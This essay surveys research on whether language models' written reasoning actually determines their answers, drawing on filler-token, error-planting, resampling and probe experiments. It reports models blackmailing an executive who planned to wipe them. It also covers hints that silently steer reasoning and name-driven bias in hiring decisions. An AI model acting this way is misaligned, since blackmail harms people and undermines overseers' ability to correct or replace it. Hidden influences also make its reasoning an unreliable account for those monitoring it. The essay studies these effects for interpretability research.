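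The researchers then repeated the main experiment in a larger room, using a toy frog and pointing out the blue wall to the students beforehand. Shadowing speech had the same effect as before. Another 16 students clapped the rhythms instead and mostly chose the correct corner. Clapping reduced their accuracy, but significantly less than shadowing speech did.

Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues also tested whether shadowing speech had merely kept people from noticing the blue wall. They hid a sticker directly behind either the blue or the white wall, then carried both walls out of the room, so that only colour marked the hiding place. People who were shadowing speech still chose the correct wall far more often than chance. The researchers concluded that people can notice and remember colour and shape without language, but need language to combine them.

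### Instructions and bigger rooms

That conclusion hasn't held up well. Ratliff and Newcombe (2008), in *Is language necessary for human spatial reorientation?*, reproduced the original result when people hadn't been told explicitly what to remember, but not when they had. A spatial second task interfered with the use of the coloured wall at least as much as speech did. In a room larger than the original, neither task interfered. Hupbach, Hardt and colleagues, in *Spatial reorientation*, also found that a spatial task could disrupt people's reorientation.

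The rhythm control was careful, but it could rule out only the kind of difficulty that a rhythm creates, and clapping doesn't require people to keep track of locations. If a silent spatial task impairs performance as much as speech does, the effect of speech may not be specific to language.

*Dual-Task Interference in Spatial Reorientation* (2013) reports that shadowing disrupted people only when their instructions were unclear and the room contained irrelevant things to look at. Shadowing nonsense syllables had about the same effect as shadowing prose. If people were combining colour and shape by building sentences, nonsense would be expected to disrupt them less than prose, because it occupies speech but has no grammar or meaning.

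People who can find the correct corner while repeating someone else's words don't need inner speech to do it, at least under those conditions. They may still use inner speech when they can, and it may help most when nobody has told them what to look for.

Masking has given clearer results on other tasks. Nedergaard, Wallentin and Lupyan reviewed 101 studies in *Verbal interference paradigms* (2023) and found that inner speech probably helps people remember and sort things with obvious names, remind themselves of their current task, and hold intermediate results in mental arithmetic. They found less evidence that people need it to combine different kinds of information, as in the blue room, or to work out what others believe. Mental arithmetic is the closest of these to a language model's written reasoning, which also stores intermediate results in words.

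### Four conditions

An experimenter can put any text between the question and the model's answer. In this invented example, a model answers 1,000 maths problems in four conditions. Three of the conditions include such a text, and the three texts have the same number of tokens.

| Text between question and answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Meaningless filler (counting up from 1) | 46% |
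| Unrelated prose (a history of tea) | 43% |
| The model's own reasoning | 88% |

Reasoning improves accuracy by 48 points over a direct answer. From those two conditions alone, the experimenter could not tell how much of the gain comes from what the reasoning says.

Filler accounts for 6 of them. Its numbers are the same for every problem and contain no clue to any answer, so the gain must come from having more text.

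Accuracy is 3 points lower with the history of tea than with the numbers. This could mean that meaningful but irrelevant text distracts the model, or just that this model handles numbers better. If the gap were much larger, with accuracy at 10% for the tea passage, the passage would clearly be disrupting the model, and comparing it with real reasoning would greatly exaggerate how much the content of the reasoning matters.

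Finally, the model does 45 points better with its own reasoning than with the tea passage. Both are fluent prose of the same length, so this gap comes closest to measuring how much the answers depend on the reasoning's content. However, it includes any gain from copying a result from the last line, and it doesn't show which earlier lines were needed. A more cautious estimate would compare the reasoning with the best of the irrelevant texts, which gives a gap of 42 points, and a better filler might reduce that further.

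If the numbers had raised accuracy to 88%, the content would have made no difference to the score, as with the dots in the forty-number example.

### From no benefit to some

For a while, filler seemed not to help widely used models. Lanham and colleagues (2023) found no benefit from dots, and *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) cites similar results for Claude 2 and GPT-3.5. A commenter on *LLMs are mostly not helped by filler tokens* argued that this was to be expected, because text that is meaningless for every task gives the model no information about the task at hand and so should make no difference or do harm.

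Text can help a model even when it carries no useful information, because each added token gives the model another position at which to compute. Pfau and colleagues showed this by training small networks on problems that split into parallel parts, including one similar to finding three numbers that add up to zero. On some of these problems, networks given meaningless filler did as well as networks that wrote out their reasoning. The networks needed special training to use the filler, but the researchers warned that the failure of models at the time to use it did not mean larger models would fail too.

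Larger models did turn out to benefit. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Greenblatt found a measurable gain from repeats or filler in models as early as Claude 3 Opus, with no special training. The same post comes close to running all four conditions. On 907 mostly easy competition problems, Claude Opus 4.5 got these scores:

| Text before the answer | Correct answers |
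|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Counting to 300 | 51% |
| Dots | 50% |
| 300 words of lorem ipsum | 51% |
| Reasoning (up to 12,000 tokens) | 90.6% |

Lorem ipsum is the garbled Latin that designers use as placeholder text. It looks like prose but doesn't mean much, so it is only a rough substitute for a history of tea. The model also had far more room for reasoning than for filler. But more filler probably wouldn't have closed the gap, since accuracy was 51.5% when the numbers went up to 1,000 and 50.2% when they went up to 3,000. On these problems, filler produced about a seventh of the gain from reasoning, and most of the rest presumably depended on the reasoning's content.

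Repeating the problem five times also raised the score to 51%. The strongest Claude models gained about as much from repetition as from filler, while weaker models generally gained more from repetition.

Greenblatt cautions that filler may help only with arithmetic. The competition problems involve a lot of arithmetic, and the gains were larger on pure arithmetic problems, where Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 46.8% to 58.7%.

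Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found gains on other kinds of problem in two open-weight models. With filler, DeepSeek V3 improved from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations and from 61% to 70% on questions such as what the last letter of an Indian state's capital is. Kimi K2 improved from 18% to 36% on the equations. When adding two recalled facts, DeepSeek V3 gained only 3 points overall. Filler turned about 9% of its answers from wrong to right, so it must also have turned about 6% from right to wrong.

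Baherwani and colleagues compared 13 models on arithmetic with five to seven nested operations and on multiplying four-digit numbers. Each model saw ten solved examples and then had to answer either immediately or after counting from 1 to 100. These are some of the results:

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
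| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | 14.1% | 77.0% | 82.7% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |

How much filler helps varies by model and task. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7 points on one task and none on the other. GPT-5.5 scored above 98% on both tasks without filler, so it had almost no room to improve. Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, 30 points on arithmetic, but the researchers couldn't write the start of that model's reply for it, and they warn that its results may partly reflect which responses they were able to count.

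Training doesn't reliably make filler more useful either. When the researchers rewarded Qwen3-235B for correct answers after filler, it came to write certain kinds far more often, such as lists of colours and fruits. But by the end of training, it was little more accurate with filler than without.

### What the extra tokens do

Filler might improve a model's score by giving it more positions in which to work on the question, or by changing how it reads the prompt. Perhaps a long row of numbers suggests that the question calls for care. The instructions in Greenblatt's experiments also said that the numbers were there to give the model extra space to process the problem. Deleting that explanation, or calling the numbers distractors instead, changed Claude Opus 4.5's score by no more than a point. The wording is therefore an unlikely cause of the improvement, though the numbers themselves could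 still act as a cue.

Brauer and colleagues have better evidence that the model is working on the question. Filler didn't help when they put it before the question, where the model couldn't yet work on the answer. If filler were only a signal to be careful, one might expect it to help in either place. The order of the filler also mattered. When DeepSeek V3 had to recall one fact and add a number to it, it was about 10 points less accurate with scrambled numbers or letters than with ordered ones.

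A result from Baherwani and colleagues doesn't fit this explanation. They blocked the filler positions in Qwen3-235B from reading any of the text before them, including the question. Filler still helped the model on multiplication problems given without solved examples, so the model wasn't using those positions to work on the problem. The filler may instead have changed how the model spread its attention over the rest of the text.

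The two results come from different models and tasks, and filler could help in more than one way. So in the invented example, some of the 6 points that the model gained from counting might not come from extra computation. An experimenter would need to block attention from the filler to the question, or put the filler before the question, and measure how much of the gain remained.

A reader cannot tell from the filler what the model computed. In one test, Baherwani and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers but to reply "N/A" if the product was odd. With filler, it correctly replied "N/A" for 44.5% of odd products, up from 33.5% without filler, and it did not get worse at multiplying. Filler did not help significantly with more complicated conditions. Bürger and colleagues conclude from work like this that, in general, even when a model needs many forward passes to process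 something, the words it writes during those passes could be about something else.

### Where the comparison with people fails

Filler can improve a model's performance because it gives the model extra forward passes. This would be a strange result in a psychology experiment, where shadowing speech leaves a person with less capacity for the main task.

A person has to do the second task, whereas the model is usually given filler that is already written. Brauer and colleagues also had Kimi K2.5 write its own filler, which it managed in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, accuracy on the systems of equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with dots and to 45.8% with counting. A person would probably be worse at solving equations while counting aloud than in silence. A closer match to shadowing would have the model write something difficult, such as a translation, and then answer a question about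 something else.

The baselines also differ. A silent person can still reason in words, which an unrelated verbal task can disrupt, but a model that has to answer directly has no verbal reasoning to disrupt. If filler makes the model do worse than it does when answering directly, the filler must be interfering with something else.

Filler can lower accuracy. On pure arithmetic, Greenblatt found that it cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53.2% to 31.8%, although repeating the problem raised it to 68.3%. The same model benefited from filler when it had to chain facts together. Baherwani and colleagues found an even larger drop in Qwen3.5-397B, which got 90.6% of multiplications right with no filler and slightly more after a list of Fibonacci numbers, but almost none after lists of animals, fruits or colours. It failed after those lists because it wrote at length instead of using the short answer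 format, not because it could no longer multiply.

Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, found a similar problem with a memory test borrowed from psychology. The test shows a series of letters and asks each time whether the current one matches the letter a certain number of places back. Other researchers had taken GPT-3.5's poor performance at two and three places back as a sign of limited working memory. Hu and Lewis checked which letters the models named. One weak model, told to look two places back, almost always named the letter one place back. GPT-3.5 and some other models tended to start correctly and then drift to an easier version of the task.

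Solved examples can show a model what the filler is for, but they can also reverse its effect. Without examples, random numbers and the digits of pi made Qwen3-235B worse at multiplication. With ten examples that contained the same filler, both made it better, while the kinds of filler that had helped most without examples made it worse. A researcher who tried only one kind of filler with one prompt could have reported either an improvement or a decline.

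## Giving one solver's reasoning to another

In replay, the third of Hayes's controls, an experimenter gives recorded reasoning to a solver to see whether it changes the answer. With people, the solver has to be someone new, because the original speaker remembers the task. A language model retains nothing from an earlier run unless the text is in its prompt, so the experimenter can also give the reasoning back to the model that wrote it.

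Suppose a model picks option B 40% of the time when it answers directly, and 75% of the time after reading another model's argument for B. The argument may have persuaded it, or any text of that length might have had the same effect. To find out, the experimenter needs a contrast condition, such as a matched passage with irrelevant or opposite content. If an equally long argument about some other question also raises the rate to 75%, the content of the argument for B made no difference. If the irrelevant argument raises the rate only to 45%, and an argument for C lowers it to 10%, the content clearly mattered. Even then, giving a model another's reasoning shows only that a text can change its answer, not that the model needed the text to reach that answer.

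No published study seems to apply Hayes's third control to language models by name, but researchers have arrived at similar designs. They pass one model's reasoning to another, plant an error and let the model continue, edit an intermediate result, or move reasoning to a different prompt.

### From one model to another

*Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer* (Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar, 2026) comes closest to Hayes's design. Four "sender" models wrote reasoning for questions on arithmetic, science and common sense. Each sender then rewrote its reasoning to include one fatal error while keeping the length and tone the same. Seven "receiver" models answered the questions without the senders' reasoning, and again with each version in the prompt.

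On grade-school arithmetic, receivers given sound reasoning corrected 73% of the answers they had got wrong alone, and those given corrupted reasoning went wrong on 49% of the questions they had got right. On science questions, the figures were 64% and 28%. These opposite effects are what one would expect if the content of the reasoning matters.

The exact rates are less trustworthy. One receiver, Gemma3-12B, got only 50 of 757 science questions right by itself, when guessing among four options would have got about 190. It was presumably answering in the wrong format, and the sound reasoning may have "corrected" 95% of its mistakes partly by showing it the right format. Annotators also judged about a quarter of the corrupted passages they checked to be incoherent, so some receivers may have been confused rather than misled. Giving receivers an irrelevant passage in the same format would have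 helped to measure both problems. The prompt also instructed receivers to use the logic provided, so the reasoning served as an instruction, much as it does for Hayes's newcomers.

A model given another model's reasoning can also copy the answer without following the argument for it. To prevent this, Pal, Bau and Singh had another model delete any explicit statement of the answer before passing the reasoning on (*Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, 2026). They gave five models 100 questions that required calculating a clinical value from a patient's notes. With no reasoning, pairs of models gave the same answer 25% of the time on average. When both models were given the same reasoning, either written by one model or assembled from several, agreement rose to as much as 66%. They agreed more often on wrong answers as well as right ones.

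Accuracy depended heavily on which model wrote the reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B got 45% of the questions right with no reasoning but only 24% with reasoning from a much smaller model, Nemotron 1.5B. Reasoning from the larger QwQ-32B raised Nemotron's accuracy from 10% to 34%. Extra text alone can't easily explain both the drop and the rise. The receiving models may still have had little work left to do, since reasoning can contain nearly the whole calculation even after its final answer is deleted.

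In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked at when borrowed reasoning starts to help. They split each piece of reasoning into ten parts and gave receivers the first part, then the first two, and so on. On AIME competition problems, when receivers had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers came only once the answer had appeared in the borrowed text. When they could continue reasoning before answering, 88% came before it had appeared there.

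The first figure is good evidence of copying. The second suggests that receivers can build on an unfinished argument, but it includes problems they could have solved without help. Alone, the four receivers solved 16% to 46% of the problems, and each additional part gave them another chance to be right. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* offers a better comparison because it measures improvement over what the receiver could do alone. That 2026 paper gave reasoning from a related 32-billion-parameter model to the small Qwen3-0.6B. As little as the first 20% of that reasoning was enough for the smaller model to solve problems it had previously failed.

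Copying takes a different form when the answer has many parts. Cheng and colleagues used logic puzzles whose solutions assign several attributes to several people. When receivers first got a puzzle right, they had been given an average of 83% of the solution if they had to answer immediately, compared with 38% if they could continue the reasoning.

Reasoning also seems to transfer better between related models. *CoT-X* (2025) reports this for eight models from the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families, and suggests that related models write and read reasoning in more compatible formats. A failed transfer between unrelated models could therefore result from an unfamiliar format, even if the reasoning was useful to the model that wrote it.

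### Planting an error

Experimenters avoid the problem of unrelated models by giving a model its own reasoning with one step altered. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 by adding mistakes. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested how the effect of the altered step depends on task difficulty.

They started with 7,691 questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly in several steps. They altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. On arithmetic problems, they changed a number or an operation. On other questions, they added false statements, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. The model could ignore the error, openly correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer. Jia and Mu repeated the experiment on two other small models. The table shows how often each model gave a wrong answer.

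| Questions | Gemma-2-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

For Gemma, whose accuracy fell from 86.5% on the first set to 57.9% on the last, errors had more effect on harder questions. But Jia and Mu had altered numbers only on the easy questions, so they then tested both altered numbers and false statements on easy and hard arithmetic problems. Difficulty increased the effect of both, but much more for altered numbers, which led to wrong answers 3.9% of the time on the easy problems and 64.5% on the hard ones. For false statements, the rates were 6.5% and 18.6%.

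In a statistical model of all 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation. That figure overstates the effect of difficulty, because the model defined it as which of four groups of tasks a question came from, so it included any other differences between the groups. The comparison among exam subjects is more convincing, since the format and the types of alteration were the same. Across those subjects, the rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% on a set of questions about global facts.

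The automatic labels also exaggerated the differences between tasks. In a random sample, human annotators found that Gemma had followed the error in 24% of cases on BIG-Bench Hard, while the labels gave 44%. The annotators' rates were 15% on the exam questions and zero on grade-school maths, so the order of the tasks stayed the same.

Jia and Mu conclude that a model's answers come to depend on its written reasoning as tasks approach the limit of its ability. This fits the evidence from removing the reasoning, but the experiment alone doesn't establish it. A model that is unsure of a fact may accept a confident false statement and change its answer, even if its original reasoning contributed nothing.

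As with the mistakes added in 2023, a harmless edit might have changed some answers too, especially on hard questions. A natural control would be to reword the same step without changing its meaning, delete the rest and see how often the answer still changes. Jia and Mu do have some evidence that the content of the planted error mattered, since words from it reappeared more often in continuations that ended in a wrong answer than in those that ignored the error.

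The DeepSeek model, which specialises in reasoning, rarely followed the errors, perhaps because it tends to check its work. A model that needs to write to check its work could score close to zero on this test and still depend heavily on its written reasoning.

### Editing a form

When someone edits a model's free-form reasoning, it is rarely clear exactly what the answer should become. Some software avoids this problem by having a model fill in a form before it decides. For example, a model grading a chemistry answer might tick off the points the student made, then add up the marks. A teacher who disagreed with a tick could change it and expect the grade to change too.

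In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does. They chose four tasks in which the form fully determines the decision, so each edited form has exactly one correct decision. They added an error to forms the model had filled in correctly and corrected forms it had got wrong, then asked the model for a decision based on the edited form. The table shows averages calculated from their results for 12 models.

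| Task | Decision matched the model's own form | Decision matched the edited form | Both matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| Checking claims with a list of questions | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| Checking statements against a table | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| Tracing a computer program | 46% | 30% | 23% |

Somov and colleagues emphasise the gap between the first and last columns, which exaggerates the effect of editing because passing two tests is harder than passing one. If a model adds up marks correctly 80% of the time, whether or not anyone has edited the form, it will pass both tests about 64% of the time. It is fairer to compare the first column with the second. In that comparison, editing made little difference in chemistry, and decisions in the table task matched the edited forms more often than the originals. But models were clearly less likely to follow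 edited forms when checking claims and tracing programs.

The programs provide the best evidence that models bypass the written reasoning. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, gave an output that matched its own trace 74% of the time, but matched an edited trace only 17% of the time. The model could still see the program, so it could work out the output without the trace.

The researchers also had eight of the models pass the form to a separate tool, which computed the decision. Most of the gaps between passing one test and passing both shrank to less than 3 points. This is a practical solution for the teacher, but the model now only has to copy the form accurately, because the tool ensures that the decision follows from it.

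Models may have ignored some edits because the edited form contradicted the question. Somov and colleagues therefore told the models that someone might have altered the form and that it took priority over the original question. For Qwen3-8B, the strongest version of this instruction raised the share of cases that passed both tests from 52% to 63% in chemistry, but lowered it from 31% to 21% in claim checking. Training the model to prefer answers that followed the edits raised the chemistry figure to 73% but left the claim-checking figure almost unchanged.

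Models generally followed edits that introduced errors more often than edits that corrected them. Somov and colleagues conclude that a form can disrupt a right answer more easily than it can repair a wrong one. But they corrected the form only where the model had filled it in wrongly. Those cases were probably harder, which could explain at least some of the difference.

### Moving reasoning to a different prompt

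Experimenters can also keep the reasoning the same and change the question. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) used this method to study how a hint influences reasoning that never mentions it.

They asked a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model each multiple-choice question 100 times with a hint and 100 times without. The hint said, for instance, that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They selected 40 questions on which the hint made that answer at least 10 percentage points more common. For each, they chose one piece of reasoning that had reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They pasted its first sentence after the question without the hint and had the model continue 100 times. They then did the same with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

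The more sentences they transplanted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, without a jump at any one sentence. Since the new prompt didn't contain the hint, the hint could only have influenced the answer through the transplanted text. When they transplanted the complete reasoning, the total increase was the indirect effect *p(q, r′) − p(q, r)*.

Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". On their account, the model reasons its way to an answer rather than settling on the hinted one and then inventing an argument for it. The hint slightly biases many small choices along the way, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. Across all the reasoning they collected, the word "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, appeared 30% less often when there was a hint.

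A made-up example shows how small biases can add up. Suppose a model writes 21 sentences of reasoning, each independently favouring answer A or B, and chooses the answer that more sentences favour. Without a hint, each sentence is equally likely to favour either, so the model answers B half the time. If a hint raises the chance that each sentence favours B from 50% to 60%, the model answers B about 83% of the time. A reader would find no individual sentence odd, because each could easily have appeared without the hint. Real sentences aren't independent, so an early bias could grow as later sentences build on it, or disappear if the model reconsiders.

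However, the gradual increase alone doesn't show that the hint biased every step. The researchers chose reasoning that ended in the hinted answer, and almost any reasoning that ends in B will probably lead a model towards B as it reads more of it. Reasoning that happened to reach B without a hint might produce a similar curve, and only a difference between the two curves would show how the hint's influence was spread. The finding about "Wait" is better evidence on this point because it compares reasoning written with and without a hint.

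Macar and colleagues found a similar pattern in hiring decisions. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates whose résumés were identical but whose names suggested different genders and ethnicities. The names affected which remarks the model made, such as that a candidate was overqualified. Differences in these remarks statistically accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap in decisions between Black women and white men. That may be an overestimate, because the analysis also counts sentences that merely announce the decision as remarks that carry the names' influence. The result was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés.

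### Text the model would not have written

Planted errors and edited forms are unlike what the model would normally write at that point, so its response to them may reveal little about how it uses its own reasoning. It may ignore them because they're out of place, when its own sentences might have had more influence, or it may follow them because it treats them as instructions.

One reply is to have the model write the replacement text itself. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, developed this method, called resampling, to measure how much each sentence matters. It works as follows:

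1. Take a piece of reasoning and choose a sentence *S*.
2. Keep everything up to and including *S*, have the model finish 100 times, and record the answers.
3. Delete *S* and everything after it, then have the model continue 100 times from the sentence before.
4. From this second set, keep only the continuations that begin with a sentence whose meaning differs from that of *S*.
5. Compare the two sets of answers.

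The importance of *S* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of answers:

*importance(S)* = the sum, over all answers *a*, of *p′(a)* × ln(*p′(a)* / *p(a)*).

Here *p(a)* is the share of continuations that give answer *a* when *S* is present, and *p′(a)* is the share when a different sentence replaces *S*. The score is zero if the two distributions are the same.

In an invented example, the model gives the right answer in 80 of 100 continuations with *S*, and one particular wrong answer in the other 20. After the researchers delete *S*, the model writes much the same sentence again in 60 of its 100 new attempts, and 48 of those are right. In the other 40 attempts it writes something different, and only 12 of those, or 30%, are right. The importance of *S* is

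0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2) = −0.29 + 0.88 ≈ 0.58.

Without the fourth step, the comparison would be between 80% and 60%, and the score would be only 0.10. The sentence would seem unimportant merely because the model tends to write it again.

Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to 20 responses to difficult maths problems. One problem asked how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and takes three digits, while each of the other four takes four. The model first counted four for every digit and got 20. In the thirteenth sentence, it decided to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, and its chance of reaching the right answer rose sharply. Early answering did not detect this sentence's effect, because the model had chosen a method but not yet carried it out.

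More generally, sentences that made plans or expressed doubt had the highest importance scores, whereas early answering gave calculations the highest scores. The two methods measure different things. Once a model has decided to convert a number to decimal, it will probably do the calculation even if someone deletes its first attempt. The calculation moves the model closer to an answer that the plan has largely determined.

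The same method can measure how one sentence affects another. In a problem about page numbers, the model planned to count how many times the digit 4 appears in the units place. That plan raised the probability of a later sentence, in which the model started on the 4s, by 39 percentage points.

A model may also return to a deleted idea several sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues therefore resampled repeatedly until the idea stayed away, and measured its importance only from continuations where it never came back. They applied this method to reasoning that had ended in blackmail, collected from four models. In the scenario, a model managing a company's email learns that an executive plans to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Sentences about the model's own survival disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling, and their importance was only about 0.001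 to 0.003, lower than that of sentences that laid out a plan.

Macar and colleagues think the statements about survival are closer to rationalisations than causes, though they don't consider the evidence definitive. The model reads about the planned wipe in the emails whether or not it writes about surviving it, so a concern for survival could still influence its decision after those sentences are deleted. The continuations in which an idea never returns may also differ from the rest in other ways, so comparing the two groups may not isolate the effect of the idea.

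The researchers also compared resampling with artificial edits. They inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives, to see whether these would prevent blackmail. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other models or contexts had little effect on the rate of blackmail. Sentences that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, and some reduced the rate by as much as 100%.

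This supports the objection to artificial edits, but the two kinds of sentence may also have differed in content. A handwritten line such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could go anywhere, while a sentence the model generates at that point is more likely to address its current plan. The models also responded to the artificial edits. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the model's immediate plan 65% of the time, compared with 67% for resampled ones. The difference was larger in the final decision, so the models may have considered the handwritten doubts and then returned to blackmail.

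Resampling takes a lot of computation. A typical response in the maths experiment had 144 sentences, so testing every one with 100 continuations would take more than 14,000 runs. The method also works poorly on sentences that the model nearly always writes, because resampling them produces too few different replacements to compare. Bogdan and colleagues warn that scores become unreliable with fewer than about ten. An experimenter who wants to know how a model would handle a mistake it would never write itself, such as 7 × 8 = 54, still has to insert the mistake.

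## Tracing the answer inside the model

Anyone with a copy of a language model can record all of its internal activity partway through a sentence, change one part and let the model continue, which no psychologist can do with a person's brain. This activity consists of a list of numbers, usually thousands of them, for each token at each layer. Researchers can read these numbers to see how early the answer appears, or overwrite some of them to see whether the answer changes.

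### Predicting the answer before the reasoning

A probe is a small classifier that learns to read information, such as the coming answer, from internal activity. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, built probes for five small models and four kinds of yes-or-no question. Their method has three steps:

1. Give the model 500 questions and record its activity at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before its reasoning.
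2. Let it reason and answer. Average the recorded activity over the questions it answered "yes", do the same for "no", and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction.
3. On 500 new questions, measure how closely the activity at the colon lines up with that direction.

The probe's score is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" question lines up better with the probe than a randomly chosen "no" question. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The table gives averages for the five models, calculated from the published results.

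| Task | Accuracy gained from reasoning | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 1.2 points | 0.996 |
| Judging social behaviour | −0.2 points | 0.996 |
| Judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 9.4 points | 0.910 |
| Logical deduction | 9.7 points | 0.748 |

Cox and colleagues conclude that models often settle on an answer before they start reasoning. They think the probes predicted answers poorly on logic because the models worked out those answers in the text. This explanation fits the first two rows and the last, but reasoning helped about as much on sport as on logic, and the sport answers were much easier to predict. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning on logic, and its logic answers were also the most predictable.

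If a probe can predict the answer from the network's state at the colon, the network may already have worked the answer out. Or that state may only make it likely to recall a certain fact, which it then writes down and uses. In the second case, the answer still depends on the written text. Similarly, you might correctly predict which flat a friend will choose before she has compared them, even though the comparison convinces her.

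Removing the reasoning helps to separate the two cases. When Cox and colleagues replaced it with an ellipsis, the models seldom changed their answers. This is better evidence that many answers were already settled, though the experiment included only questions the models had answered correctly.

They also steered the models by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the model's activity as it wrote, or subtracting it to push towards "no". Steering flipped more than half of the answers. Equally strong pushes in random directions flipped fewer, although in the smaller models they could still flip about half, as one would expect if the pushes had reduced the model to guessing. Steering had little success in the one reasoning model they tried.

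Steering shows that the direction can affect the answer, but not that the answer was already fixed at the colon. The researchers steered the model at every token it wrote, and continued steering towards "yes" could influence the answer even if none had been fixed beforehand.

Cox and colleagues also examined the text that models wrote under steering. For example, the sentence "Lionel Messi shot a free throw" is implausible because Messi is a footballer and free throws belong to basketball. A steered model might write that Messi plays basketball and conclude that the sentence is plausible, which they call confabulation. Or it might get both facts right and still conclude that the sentence is plausible, which they call non-entailment. They found both patterns, along with a good deal of reasoning that had both false facts and faulty logic. Non-entailment suggests that steering affected the answer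 without going through the text, but confabulation doesn't suggest this, because the invented fact may have produced the answer.

### Reasoning for show

Reasoning models write much longer texts, so the answer has more time to change. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* tested how well a model's final answer could be predicted at each point in the text, using multiple-choice questions and several models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers predicted the answer in three ways: with a probe, by forcing the model to answer immediately, and by asking another language model to guess from the text so far. They call reasoning performative to the extent that the first two methods predict the answer better than the third.

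On the MMLU exam questions, which mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers often matched the final answer from the beginning, while the reader lagged behind. In one history question, the probe was confident before the model had started to reason, but the model wrote that it needed to "recall the term" and went through the options several times. On GPQA-Diamond, which has much harder science questions, all three methods did poorly at first and improved together. The model really did change its mind on a question about Python syntax. It leaned towards option B until step 38, when it remembered a rule and switched to C, and the probe switched with it.

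The word "performative" suggests pretence, but Goodfire says it doesn't mean the word that way. An early gap is also almost inevitable when a model knows the answer, because the reader has seen hardly any text yet. A teacher who knows the answer and explains it from first principles would produce the same gap. The gap does show that the model could have answered sooner. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95% saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept about 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, it saved 33% with no loss of accuracy.

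Probes that read a single token were right at most 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Those that combined activity from the whole text so far averaged 88% on MMLU. A probe with that much information might work out an answer that the model itself hasn't reached. The forced answers are a useful check on this, since the model has to produce them itself.

Goodfire also looked at second thoughts, marked by words such as "Wait". They appeared half as often in responses where the probe's confidence was high, so they seem to reflect uncertainty. But individual second thoughts didn't reliably coincide with a change in the probe's prediction.

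### The commitment boundary

A model that needs to reason may not need all the text it writes. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut the reasoning off after each sentence, forced the model to answer, and measured its confidence. They excluded questions the model got right without reasoning and questions on which reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5.

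In a made-up example, the model's confidence is 0.10 with no reasoning, then 0.12, 0.15, 0.88, 0.90 and 0.90 after each of five sentences. The third sentence is the commitment boundary because it brings the largest increase, 0.73. Scalena and colleagues call the sentences after the boundary epiphenomenal, a philosophical term for something that accompanies a process without affecting it.

Every text has a point where confidence increases most, so finding this boundary is informative only if the increase is sharp. When gpt-oss-20b solved competition maths problems, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. In all the models and tasks tested, confidence stayed above the halfway mark after the boundary. The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the text in a Gemma 4 model, and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b.

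Before the boundary, models sometimes became confident in a different answer and then dropped it. Texts in which this happened were more than twice as long as the others. When gpt-oss-20b attempted the same problem several times, most of these temporary answers recurred, so they seem to be a regular part of how the model works through the problem.

The researchers then changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on hard competition problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers up to the boundary, the model still gave its original answer in 61% of cases, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. When they changed half the numbers, these rates fell to 27% and 72%.

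That comparison isn't quite fair. In the first test, the researchers also deleted everything after the boundary, whereas in the second they left the earlier text intact, so the model could still rely on it. The last figure also means that heavily altering the text after the boundary changed 28% of answers, so the model was evidently still reading that text, though the original version may have added nothing.

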